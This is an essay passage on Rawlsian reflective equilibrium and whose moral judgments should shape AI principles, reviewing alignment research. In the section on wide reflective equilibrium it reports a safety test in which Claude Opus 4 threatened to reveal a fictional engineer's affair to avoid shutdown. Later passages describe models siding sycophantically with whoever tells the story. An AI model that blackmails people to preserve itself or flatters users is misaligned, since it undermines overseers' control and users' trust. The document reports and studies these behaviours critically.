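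Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed in 2021 to start with surveys and then assess the results using ethical theories. Surveys can reach far more people than interviews can, and the theories are meant to stop a common prejudice from becoming policy. But a survey may not record considered judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman got opposite majorities from non-philosophers just by changing the wording of a question, and a survey's wording could accidentally have the same effect. The theories do not solve this problem by themselves, because someone has to choose which theories to use, and a utilitarian and a Kantian would remove different opinions as prejudices.

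All three proposals would let researchers investigate Rawls's claim that the conditions of fair choice are widely acceptable. They might find that most people think wealth and religion should not influence a choice of principles, but that few object to using probabilities. The original position would then give most people an argument for equal liberty but not for the difference principle. The public proposals also make it harder to dismiss the groups of students who chose a guaranteed minimum in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's laboratory, because their choice is some evidence of what real people find acceptable, even though it is no evidence of what Rawls's parties would do.

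### Observations or building materials?

Whether it makes sense to combine different people's judgments depends on what we take those judgments to be. Dworkin describes two models. On the natural model, principles of justice exist whether or not anyone accepts them, and our convictions are observations of them. A philosopher is like a naturalist who works out the shape of an extinct animal from its bones. On the constructive model, she is like a sculptor who finds some bones and carves the animal that fits them best, without claiming that it ever existed. The philosopher takes people's convictions as given and tries to construct a consistent programme that a community can follow in public.

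The models give different advice when convictions conflict. An official may believe it is unjust to punish an attempted murder as severely as a successful one, but also that guilt depends only on what a person intended. On the natural model, he may keep both beliefs and trust that someone will eventually discover a principle that reconciles them, as an astronomer keeps reliable data that no theory yet explains. On the constructive model, he has to give one up for now. Dworkin thinks it is unfair for officials to act on intuitions they cannot fit into a public theory, since these might conceal prejudice or self-interest.

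Pooling people's convictions makes sense on the constructive model, because a community that wants a programme all its members can follow needs one that fits the convictions they share. But Dworkin calls pooling "self-destructive" on the natural model. If we include everyone's convictions, each person will think we are using false observations, and if we include only the convictions everyone shares, each person will think we are discarding accurate observations.

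Dworkin's case against pooling judgments on the natural model is too strong. Astronomers combine measurements from several observers even though each observer trusts her own. Suppose three people each have a 70 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a practice is unjust, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will be right about 78 per cent of the time, so each person has reason to take the others' judgments seriously. The gain disappears if all three make the same mistakes, as people may when they have learned their morality from the same church or newspaper. Someone who treats judgments as observations should therefore care less about how many people agree than about whether they reached their views independently. Baderin gives a similar reason for consulting people who have not absorbed a philosopher's principles.

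Dworkin thinks that Rawls needs the constructive model, partly because Rawls allows us to discard a conviction for the sake of a coherent theory even if it still seems true. But the constructive model doesn't settle whose convictions to include. In a slaveholding society, the masters might build a consistent programme around their belief that slavery is just. If the enslaved people's convictions counted too, that belief would not be shared. To say that theirs must count, we need a moral judgment that everyone who has to live under the programme should have a say in it. Rawls represents much the same judgment by making the parties equals. The original position can therefore help decide whose judgments count, but the slaveholders will reject it for the same reason that they refuse to consult the people they have enslaved.

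### When two equilibria are equally good

On either model, different people may finish with different principles. Critics infer that reflective equilibrium leads to relativism, since a principle would be justified only for the person or group that reached it. If one society's judgments support the difference principle and another's support a caste system, each may seem justified for the people who accept it, with no further question of which is right.

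According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon replies that when someone else reaches a conflicting equilibrium, we can ask where we diverged. We may have started from different considered judgments, changed different judgments along the way, or considered different principles. At each point we can ask whether we made the better decision or should now change our own view. A defender of caste may never have considered a principle that didn't rank people by birth, or he may have discounted what people in the lower castes told him. If so, we can say that his principles are less well justified than ours, not merely less justified for us.

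Sometimes we may find no fault on either side. Suppose the woman who ended with Q met a twin who began with the same five judgments and ended with P. They would trace their disagreement to the tie at step 1, where neither had a reason to prefer her own choice. Scanlon would say that their views are equally justified. This is pluralism, not relativism, because the claim that two views are equally justified is as objective as the claim that one is better justified. A moral realist could agree, but would add that at most one of the twins is right. Similarly, two historians can draw conflicting conclusions from the same records without either reasoning badly.

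This is a good reply to the charge of relativism, but it leaves a political problem, because two citizens who disagree about P and Q still have to live under one tax system. The original position may lead them to agree on equal liberty of conscience. But if they disagree about how the parties should treat risk, each can describe an original position in which the parties choose the principle she favors. To settle the tax system, they will need an actual procedure that both think fair, such as a vote, and the loser may have no reason to think she was mistaken about justice.

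## Whose considered judgments should count when principles for AI are chosen?

A company that builds an AI assistant has to give it principles for dealing with people in many countries. These people disagree about morality, and unlike citizens who disagree about taxes, they have no common election in which to vote. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on suitable goals or principles. Google DeepMind (2023) points out that there is no consensus on a single set of values for alignment, and some of its researchers have therefore proposed choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance.

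### A principle for a harvesting assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried this out in five online studies. They recruited 2,508 people living in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant belonged to a group of four players who harvested trees in fields of different density, and an AI assistant could add to the harvest. The participant chose one of two principles for the assistant to follow:

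- The prioritarian principle was to "collect trees for the players who are most disadvantaged" at the start of the round.
- The maximising principle was to "collect as many trees as possible". Dense fields offered bigger harvests, so the assistant would then help the players who were already better off.

Participants behind the veil learned which field they had only after choosing. A control group, also selected at random, knew beforehand. A bigger harvest was supposed to earn a bigger bonus, but the researchers paid everyone the maximum of £1.50. The other three players were computer programs, but only participants in the fourth study knew this.

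| Study | What changed | Participants analysed | Odds ratio for choosing the prioritarian principle | Odds ratio for keeping a choice against one's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First version | 209 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | Larger sample | 776 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | Real-time video game | 707 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were programs | 213 | 4.5 | No significant difference |
| 5 | Principles had only the labels "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

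The odds ratios compare participants behind the veil with the control group. If 40 per cent of the control group had chosen the prioritarian principle, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 63 per cent chose it behind the veil. The odds ratio of 9.3 is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the larger studies are a better guide to the size of the effect.

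The last column shows what people chose once they knew their position. After the harvest, each participant received a new field at random and said which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. Weidinger and colleagues focused on people whose original choice had helped them but would not help them in the new field. In study 2, 66 per cent of such people who had chosen the prioritarian principle behind the veil chose it again, compared with 30 per cent in the control group. For the maximising principle, the figures were 29 per cent behind the veil and 33 per cent in the control group. They call keeping one's choice "reflective endorsement" and treat it as a test of Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium.

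Some of the difference between 66 and 30 per cent would appear even if the veil had no effect on how people think. In the control group, everyone with a reason to switch had first picked the principle that suited their own field. Many had presumably picked it for that reason, and so dropped it when their field changed. Nobody behind the veil could have chosen for that reason. The result therefore shows that the veil removes one bad reason for choosing a principle, but not that it makes people hold principles more firmly.

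Keeping a choice also falls far short of reflective equilibrium. The participants did not compare their principle with their judgments about other cases or hear arguments against it. A participant who chose the prioritarian principle twice in eleven minutes may never have asked whether she would want a hospital to follow it.

### What the researchers had already decided

Several moral judgments shaped the experiment before any participant chose. One of the researchers explained in Nautilus that they started from the observation that AI systems, unless deliberately directed, are likely to benefit people who are already well off. That is partly a prediction, but it helps explain why the experiment is about whether to help the disadvantaged rather than, say, privacy or honesty.

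The researchers also chose the task. Players received their fields by chance, and nobody owned the assistant or had done anything to deserve its help. These features make a player's position in the group look like an arbitrary fact that a fair chooser should ignore. If one player had paid for the assistant, some participants would have thought she had a claim to the extra trees. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing this.

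They also decided that the veil would hide only the participant's field. Participants still knew their religion, their politics and how they felt about risk. In study 1, political views explained no more than 2.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, so hiding them might have made little difference here, but it could matter a great deal for a principle about how an assistant should discuss abortion. Because chance assigned the four fields, participants could reasonably think in terms of equal odds, as Harsanyi's chooser does and Rawls's parties don't. Anyone who wanted the largest expected harvest should have chosen the maximising principle.

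The most important decision was to offer only two principles. A participant who wanted to guarantee every player a decent harvest, and then collect as many trees as possible, could not choose that combination. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students, who had four principles to choose from, mostly preferred a guaranteed minimum. Some of Weidinger's participants may have preferred this too and picked the prioritarian principle as the closest option. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing a larger set of principles that includes mixed ones like this.

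The researchers wrote the descriptions of the principles too. The description of one principle called the players it would help "disadvantaged", while the other description mentioned only trees. In study 5, participants saw bar charts of the results without these descriptions, and the veil had no significant effect on their choice. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need words to reason about morality. Alternatively, the word "disadvantaged" may have invited sympathy. Study 5 was small, so it may also have missed a real effect.

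Finally, the researchers had to interpret the results. In study 1, participants behind the veil were asked to explain their choices. Whether they mentioned fairness or equality accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in those choices, on one statistical measure, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. Weidinger and colleagues infer that the veil mainly leads people to think about fairness. But participants gave their explanations after the harvest, when they may have been justifying choices made for other reasons, and "it was fairer" is an easy justification for helping the disadvantaged. Study 4 also fits this interpretation badly, because its participants still favoured the disadvantaged when they knew that the other players were computer programs, which have no claim to a fair share of trees.

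These decisions limit whose judgments the result represents, though none was unreasonable and any experiment needs some like them. The participants chose between two principles for one task, and the researchers decided nearly everything else. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence cannot by itself settle a moral question. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), they said they would like to see other uses of AI tested and the study repeated across a range of cultures.

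Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with human participants. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) turns the experiment, with its four principles, into a study of AI agents.

### Fair processes

The idea of choosing principles for AI behind a veil comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020). Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind and one of Weidinger's co-authors, argues that we should not try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even if someone found it, she could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, so she would be imposing her values on them. He looks instead for a fair way to choose principles while people still disagree, and considers three candidates.

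1. We could look for principles that people already support for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate. Rights against violence have wide support but leave most of an assistant's decisions open, while rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. Published codes of AI ethics also seem to agree, but a survey of 84 of them found that companies had written the largest share and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in them.
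2. We could ask what people would choose behind a veil. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would forbid actions that benefit nobody, and might insist on human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, and in the strongest version they would require it to bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people. He expects them to choose different principles for a personal assistant and for a system that helps run a health service.
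3. We could combine people's actual views, by adding up their preferences or by discussion and voting. Adding up runs into the problem that preferences are often inconsistent, and into theorems showing that no method of combining rankings meets a few mild conditions. Gabriel is more hopeful about discussion and voting.

The three methods Gabriel discusses for choosing AI principles draw on different judgments. Overlapping consensus uses convictions that people already share, and social choice uses whatever views they happen to hold, including ones they have hardly considered. The veil of ignorance seems to need nobody's opinions, but someone has to describe the choice made behind it, and Gabriel's description starts from the conviction that people are free and equal.

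Gabriel wants the process to include everyone willing to cooperate and to cope with widespread moral error, since people in the past accepted serious injustices. These aims can conflict, because a process that faithfully combined the opinions of a slaveholding society might have permitted slavery. Including more people helps if some of them see what the others have missed and the others have to answer them, but it does not help much if the process only counts opinions.

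Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, criticise two common views, that AI should align with human intentions and that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both are incomplete because they give too little guidance when a system affects several people in different settings. In a January 2025 talk on the same argument, Gabriel added that both have the wrong kind of justification, since neither takes seriously the need to justify AI systems' actions to the people affected. He proposes instead that the right principles for AI are the ones that fair processes produce.

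Justifying principles by the fairness of the process that chose them, like Rawls's appeal to pure procedural justice, depends on considered judgments about what makes a process fair. One such judgment is that owning the company shouldn't give anyone more say. People may find it easier to agree on these judgments than on what an AI assistant should say about euthanasia, which is a good reason to start with them. Whether anyone may impose the resulting principles on people who object is a separate question, about political authority.

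### Where developers get their judgments

To build an AI assistant, a company starts with a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of writing. The company then trains the model further to answer the way it wants. This further training requires judgments about which answers are better, and companies have taken those judgments from several groups.

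Developers are one source of considered judgments. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, they write a list of principles, and a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the list. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, notes that the principles come partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other companies' guidelines, but describes the results as norms that developers have curated. Developers have the advantage that they can see how a model behaves under a principle and then revise either the principle or the training. But they also stand to gain from the choice of principles. If an engineer judges that an assistant should be warm and encouraging, and warmth brings in subscribers, Rawls would not count that as a considered judgment until she could show that the money made no difference to her view.

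Paid raters are another source of judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they rank several answers to the same question, and the company trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Suppose a frightened patient asks whether a lump is dangerous. One rater prefers the answer that calms her, and another prefers the one that gives her the odds. Each could cite a sensible principle, but the ranking records only which answer the rater preferred. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares such raters to judges applying conflicting abstract principles, and argues that the raters have too much unexamined discretion. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial part of the rating data.

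A ranking is therefore closer to a raw preference than to a considered judgment, even when the rater has thought hard about it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that preferences in general may come from values, impulses, social pressure or addiction, and that a list of preferences does not show which. Revision also runs only one way, because the company adjusts the model to the rankings but does not normally show the raters what principle their rankings imply and ask whether they accept it.

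Companies have also consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a model. They voted on short statements on a website called Polis and could add their own. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into principles and trained a model on them. These were at least judgments about principles, and the participants had no special interest in Anthropic's success. But voting on a statement takes a few seconds, and the participants voted before they could see the model's behaviour, which might have changed their minds.

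In a 2025 consultation, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their rankings. It then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed the document in some places where the two disagreed. This is closer to reflective equilibrium, because judgments about cases led to changes in principles, and the explanations make it possible to distinguish reasons from reactions. The consultation resembles Baderin's proposal to test a theory against the public's judgments about particular cases. It also has the same gap, because OpenAI revised its principles but the participants did not then reconsider their rankings in light of them.

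More recent projects try to find out what underlies people's first answers. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) is about learning principles from people's reasons and values. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes an experiment in which people exchange messages with AI agents. The agents' instructions forbid them to manipulate or deceive participants, for instance by claiming that a celebrity holds a view he doesn't. This rule matters because a conversation turns a first reaction into a considered judgment only if the person has good reasons for changing or keeping her view.

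Whoever designs a consultation also influences it by choosing what to ask. Edelman and colleagues point out that one could ask people to make infinitely many comparisons. To find out whether someone values integrity, one has to ask about cases such as telling a painful truth, and choosing those cases requires some idea of what integrity is. A company that consults the public only about privacy and politeness won't learn what people think of its assistant replacing their jobs.

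According to a summary by the research group MINT (2025), Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutional AI all fail to justify a model's answers where people reasonably disagree. They would put less effort into involving people in training and more into making AI systems accountable to the people affected by their decisions. They want these systems to resemble public health officials, who are unelected but work under democratic oversight and can give reasons that people can contest. If someone can challenge an assistant's decision, and the institution has to answer them or change its rule, their judgment about their own case becomes a test of the principle. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI chose people for its consultation by how much they stood to lose from a model's decisions.

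People who stand to lose know things that others don't, but they also have the personal stake that Rawls's conditions exclude. A man who lost his benefits to an automated decision may be right that the rule is cruel, or he may just want his benefits back. We can test his complaint with the veil of ignorance, as the tenant tested the landlord's argument about rents. That seems better than excluding him, since a disinterested panel might never think of his objection.

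Specialists have another kind of knowledge. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, point out that people now use the same assistant for medical advice, legal work and translation, while most research on AI ethics assumes one general set of values. Professions have their own values. A doctor may ask intrusive questions and must keep the answers secret, and a lawyer may take her client's side to a degree that would be unfair in a friend. Professions have worked out these rules over many cases and arguments, and they still revise them, so the rules are more like considered judgments in equilibrium than survey answers are. But members of a profession disagree with each other, and their rules are made for the questions they face in their own work. A health service cannot decide how to divide its money among all patients from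 a doctor's duty to the patient in front of her. Many of the writers whom Asscher and Musolesi review also hold that general ethics should prevail when it conflicts with professional ethics, and on that view specialists' judgments cannot be final.

### Alignment as wide reflective equilibrium

In May 2025, Brophy proposed treating the whole training process as a search for wide reflective equilibrium. He argues that developers are already doing something similar without saying so. In his analogy, the text a model first learns from corresponds to people's unfiltered moral reactions, and raters' rankings and hand-picked examples correspond to considered judgments. A constitution supplies principles, and ethics, law and psychology supply background theories. Developers then adjust the model repeatedly until these fit together.

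Brophy thinks constitutional AI falls short of reflective equilibrium mainly because developers treat the constitution as fixed. He would draft a constitution from expert and public input, test it against varied groups' judgments about particular cases, examine both in light of background theories, and then revise whatever fits worst. He also suggests automatically scoring how well a model's answers fit its principles, so that people would review the constitution if a mismatch persisted.

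In the comparison, Brophy sometimes counts the constitution as a set of principles and sometimes as a background theory. This is a problem for justification because a constitution cannot give itself the independent support that Daniels's constraint requires. Brophy recognises part of this problem when he says that, for the model, a constitution is a set of instructions from its designers and not a theory with its own evidence.

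A mismatch between answers and principles also doesn't show which of them to change. Brophy's example is a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. He calls this a disequilibrium between the model's principles and its behaviour. Nobody would respond by changing the constitution to make blackmail more acceptable. But if a model follows a rule of confidentiality and refuses to warn a woman that her partner plans to hurt her, we may well decide to change the rule. In both cases a person has to judge the answer before it can count for or against a principle, and a score of how well answers fit principles cannot replace that judgment.

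Brophy concedes most of this. He says that the designers do the reflecting, not the model, and that companies often want to make the model safe or avoid a scandal, whereas the method aims at justified beliefs. He also warns that a single constitution based on narrow feedback will be parochial, and recommends consulting many groups and perhaps writing several constitutions. Razeghi gives another reason to keep revising. A model's answers in actual use show how it interprets a principle, so reviewers who look only at a prepared set of answers may miss its failures.

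The proposal is therefore most useful as a standard that requires developers to explain why they kept one judgment and gave up another. It doesn't specify whose judgments they should start with, and that choice can change which principles they reach.

### Two groups and one rule

Suppose a city offers tenants an AI assistant that prepares their defence against eviction. All tenants get basic advice, which costs almost nothing. A lawyer has to check any detailed work, so the assistant can do only ten hours of it a week. This week six tenants want detailed work. Carla is the worst off, and she has a very weak case that would take all ten hours. The other five need two hours each.

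| | Basic advice only | Ten hours for Carla | Two hours for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla's chance of keeping her home | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Each other tenant's chance | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Average number of homes saved | 2.05 | 2.10 | 4.05 |

The city has asked some residents to choose a rule behind a veil, offering them the same two kinds of principle that Weidinger and colleagues offered. Like most participants behind the veil in that study, the residents chose to help whoever is worst off, so Carla gets the ten hours. The city then asks two groups to test the rule.

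The first group consists of people whom public services once turned away as hopeless cases. Their fixed point is that a public service must not abandon someone because she is hard to help, and the rule fits this judgment. They also used to think that help should go where it does the most good, which conflicts with the rule. But they are less sure of this and have reason to doubt it, because officials had been wrong about several of them, so they give it up and keep the rule.

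The second group, made up of housing advisers, takes as its fixed point that a service must not let two families lose their homes to improve one tenant's chance by five percentage points. The rule requires the service to do so. When the advisers look at how the residents chose the rule, they find that the city offered only two principles, a fault that has nothing to do with Carla. They add a third, which is to save as many homes as possible once everyone has had basic advice. They argue that people behind the veil would prefer it, since someone with an equal chance of being any of the six tenants would have a 67.5 per cent chance of keeping her home, instead of 35 per cent. They adopt the new rule, and the five tenants other than Carla get the hours.

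Each group has now made its principles and judgments fit together, and neither has reasoned badly. The city can ask where they diverged, as Scanlon suggests for such conflicts. They disagree partly about facts. If the assistant took on some apparently hopeless cases and won many of them, the advisers would have to reconsider by their own standard. If it lost nearly all of them, the first group would lose its reason to distrust the estimates, though it could still hold that Carla's claim is as strong as anyone's.

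A lottery might be a compromise. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract from the AI & Humanity Lab, argues for some randomness in automated decisions. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. If Carla had one chance in six of getting the ten hours, her chance of keeping her home would rise only from 5 to about 5.8 per cent, and the average for all six people would fall from 67.5 to about 62 per cent. A chooser who had equal odds of being any of the six, and who cared only about keeping her home, would see this as a loss. As with the hospital's coin toss, the case for a lottery has to come from a judgment about fair treatment that this chooser cannot express.

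The city has good reason to consult both groups, whatever their size. It might not have learned that its estimates were doubtful without asking the people whom services had turned away, or noticed that the residents had too few principles to choose from without asking the advisers. Each group gave a reason that the other could check without sharing the same fixed point.

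## Can an AI system's own judgments count?

Everyone a company might consult about principles for AI has a social position, including its engineers and the people its system affects. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, asks whether a language model could judge more impartially because it has no such position. A model has no class, nationality or life history, but it has learned from the writing of people with very different ones. Neuman suggests that a model might approach impartiality by combining people's standpoints, rather than removing them as Rawls does, and calls the result a "view from everywhere".

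### Tests for an impartial model

In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) had already compared models' moral outlook to a choice behind the veil. All seven models they questioned ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. Neuman is more cautious in the new draft, because a model that recommends helping the poor might not be reasoning as Rawls's parties do. It might instead be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the norms of educated English-speaking institutions, or using the language of fairness because its developer rewarded that language.

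To tell these apart, Neuman proposes giving a model the same problem of justice under different instructions:

- In the default condition, researchers give the model no identity.
- In the assigned-identity condition, they tell it that it is, for example, rich or poor, an employer or a worker.
- In the veiled condition, they tell it that it doesn't know which position it will occupy. Some versions add probabilities, either equal ones or ones that depend on the size of each group.

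He would also replace familiar groups with invented ones, the Orins, Belans and Taves, so that a model cannot just repeat what people usually say about groups such as Christians and Muslims. I use the incomes below to illustrate why the details matter.

| | Orins (80% of people) | Belans (15%) | Taves (5%) | Expected income, equal chance of each group | Expected income, chances by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
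| Policy 1 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 56 |
| Policy 2 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 45 | 48.75 |

A chooser who wants the highest expected income should prefer Policy 2 if they are equally likely to be in each group, and Policy 1 if their chances are proportional to group size. Maximin selects Policy 2 in both cases. If a model picks Policy 2 whichever probabilities it is given, it may be following maximin, or it may be picking whichever policy sounds kinder. If its choice changes when researchers change only the Taves' name, to that of a real minority, it is responding to the name.

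Neuman announces data on human and model judgments in his abstract, but in the draft he submitted on 6 October 2026 he says only that researchers should make these comparisons, and he reports no results. In a related experiment, *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Bialy asked seven models to apply the theories of Rawls and the libertarian Robert Nozick to a society of sentient geometric shapes. One model showed a sophisticated understanding, while others gave confused or generic answers. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet put economic efficiency before fairness when dividing resources, unless they were told to be fair. A model that ranks fairness near the top of its values may therefore not act on that ranking.

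The results of the assigned-identity condition would be hard to interpret. If a model told to be an employer favours employers, it may be biased, or it may be playing its assigned part. A model that gives the same answer under every identity isn't necessarily impartial. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which someone reports information about two urns, and probability theory determines how much weight the report should get. Models disregarded useful reports more often when the reporter's description mentioned an identity, especially a racial one. They did so inconsistently, citing a protected identity as their reason when the label was "Black" but not when it was the Spanish word "negro". Ignoring someone's evidence can look like fairness if one checks only whether identity influenced the verdict in that person's favour.

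*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) objects more generally that paying too little attention to identity is itself a substantive position. Neuman partly accepts this. He wants a model to ignore labels when people's circumstances are the same, but to consider disadvantages and historical barriers that affect their opportunities. Deciding which facts to ignore and which to consider requires the same moral judgment that Rawls needs to decide what the veil should hide.

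### Are a model's verdicts considered judgments?

To make considered judgments, a model would have to meet Rawls's three conditions of ability, opportunity and desire. Its opportunity is good in some respects, since it is never tired or frightened and can go through many arguments quickly. But it usually has to judge a case as the user describes it, without hearing from anyone else involved.

The best evidence about ability concerns stability. If a verdict changes when nothing morally relevant has changed, something other than the merits of the case must have influenced it. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They then changed how they presented the conflicts and, for a smaller sample, changed the instructions.

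| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (disagreement among three runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A sentence added to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict, instead of after | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, placed in a separate system message | 22.5% |

Trivial edits made no more difference than asking again, but telling the story from another point of view or asking for the explanation first made more. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do better on some tests. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five more recent models on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, and each gave matching verdicts on nine or all ten. Madur also varied details such as race, age and criminal history in ten other scenarios. For the four models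 with reported figures, this changed the verdict in one to three of the ten, and in only one when the models reasoned before answering. These figures are rough because there were so few scenarios.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, got much worse results from nine models acting as agents, carrying out a task instead of answering a question. In one of their three scenarios, an agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak and must either intervene or obey an instruction to wait for legal review. Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each scenario and ran each version 100 times. How often one model took a particular action differed by 99 percentage points between paraphrases with the same facts. For eight of the nine models, the difference exceeded 50 points in at least one scenario. The choice of cases may explain the contrast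 with Madur's results, because Libert and colleagues deliberately used dilemmas in which both actions are defensible.

Some of the instability comes from how researchers word their questions. A model that answers yes to "do you approve?" should answer no to "do you oppose?", but Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that many models do not. Switching between these questions had an effect of 0.91, where 1 is the largest possible, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off. Yet when Huang asked models to rate how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 differently worded scales, their ordering of the dilemmas changed little from scale to scale. Claude Opus 5, at its maximum reasoning setting, showed only small effects of question form. So at least some models have a fairly stable position that a single yes-or-no question can misrepresent.

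The order in which cases are presented affects philosophers' verdicts too, so instability can't disqualify models altogether. We could apply Rawls's filter to models' verdicts, keeping only those that survive repetition, rewording and a change of viewpoint. This would discard many verdicts on hard cases and keep most of those on easy ones, such as that slavery is unjust, where we were already confident.

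Stability is also not enough for an AI system's judgments to count. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model by having it write arguments about moral dilemmas, compare them in pairs, and learn from the ones it preferred. After training, reversing the order of two options changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of hard cases, down from 14.3 per cent. But its moral judgment did not improve. It identified the intended moral of a fable 53.4 per cent of the time, down from 56.5 per cent. It also wrote "must" and "should" more often, so a user might well have found it more convincing.

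The same experiment bears on the desire to reach a correct decision. We don't know whether a model wants anything, but we can check whether its verdicts depend on who is asking. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave the model accounts of everyday conflicts from each side. In about 45 per cent of the conflicts, it sided with whoever was telling the story, both before and after training. If a human adviser with no stake in the quarrel did this, we would suspect her of wanting to please. Neuman adds that models may acquire something like a stake of their own once they work as long-term agents with goals that depend on their continued operation.

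*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a partial remedy for siding with the user, which is to let a model send the question to a fresh copy of itself without the biasing information. This is closer to a real veil of ignorance than anything a person can manage, because the copy doesn't have to imagine that it is ignorant. Someone who knows which party to a dispute is her friend can't make herself forget it. But the remedy works only for facts in the question, and nobody can withhold from the copy what the model learned in training.

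### What endorsement after training could show

Brophy describes alignment as a search for wide reflective equilibrium, but he leaves the reflecting to the designers. Anthropic went further in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, where it hopes that Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium of its own and endorse the document's core values after careful reflection. Anthropic acknowledges that training on the document shapes this endorsement, so it does not treat the endorsement as strong evidence that the values are right.

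That caution is justified. If a developer rewards a model for answers that fit a principle, the model will probably endorse the principle whether or not it is a good one. Daniels's independence constraint excludes such support, because the endorsement comes from the principle it is supposed to support. In the earlier odds calculation, the endorsement would multiply the odds by about 1. It shows that the training worked. If the model can also apply the principles to many new cases without contradicting itself, that is some evidence that the principles are consistent with one another.

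People's moral training isn't independent either. A woman brought up as a Quaker may endorse pacifism all her life, and we don't dismiss her view for that reason. But she has also met soldiers, read books her parents didn't choose, and lived with the consequences of her principles. An AI developer can choose the principles, the answers to reward, and the questions used to test whether the model's judgments match those principles. This is a difference of degree, and developers could reduce it.

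A developer could first test whether a model's reflection ever corrects its training. Suppose the developer trains an experimental copy on a constitution with a planted mistake, such as a rule that descendants of a town's founders deserve better public services, and then gives the copy arguments for and against every rule without rewarding either answer. If the copy endorses the planted rule as readily as the others, its endorsement is no evidence for any of them. If it rejects the planted rule and keeps the rest, its endorsement of the rest has at least passed a test it could have failed.

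Even then, the copy may have rejected the rule only because hardly anyone in its original training text defends hereditary privilege. Neuman recommends comparing models before and after their developers' further training, which would help show where a judgment comes from. Neuman and colleagues found that this training generally made models more liberal. But a judgment that a model held before this training is not independent of human opinion, since the model learned from human writing, presumably including a good deal about Rawls. For the same reason, agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks. Madur's five models, from five companies, initially gave the same verdict in 79 of 100 scenarios, but they probably learned from much of the same text.

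A model's endorsement of its principles can be stronger evidence for them only if training leaves open whether the model will endorse them. The developer would have to stop rewarding agreement with the principles, keep some cases and arguments out of training, and be willing to change a principle if the model objected for a good reason. But the developer also has safety reasons to want a model whose values do not change whenever someone offers a clever argument. It could test endorsement on experimental copies and keep the public model's values fixed.

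A developer may learn more from a model's objection than from its agreement. If a model keeps objecting to a rule that its training rewarded it for accepting, the objection is not simply a product of that reward. It might still be an error, as the studies of rewording suggest, so the developer should check whether the model still objects when the question is reworded. People can then assess the reason the model gives.

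### Source, critic or record

Whether an AI system's judgments should count depends partly on what they are used for. Someone might add them to the judgments of the people consulted about a case. The argument for this is that the system has no material stake in the outcome and can draw on more moral traditions than any one person knows. On Dworkin's natural model, though, AI systems make poor observers, because they are often unreliable and have learned from what other people wrote. On his constructive model, the judgments that matter are those of people who have to live under the principles, which AI systems do not, at least for now. Neuman likewise denies that an AI system's recommendation can make a distribution legitimate.

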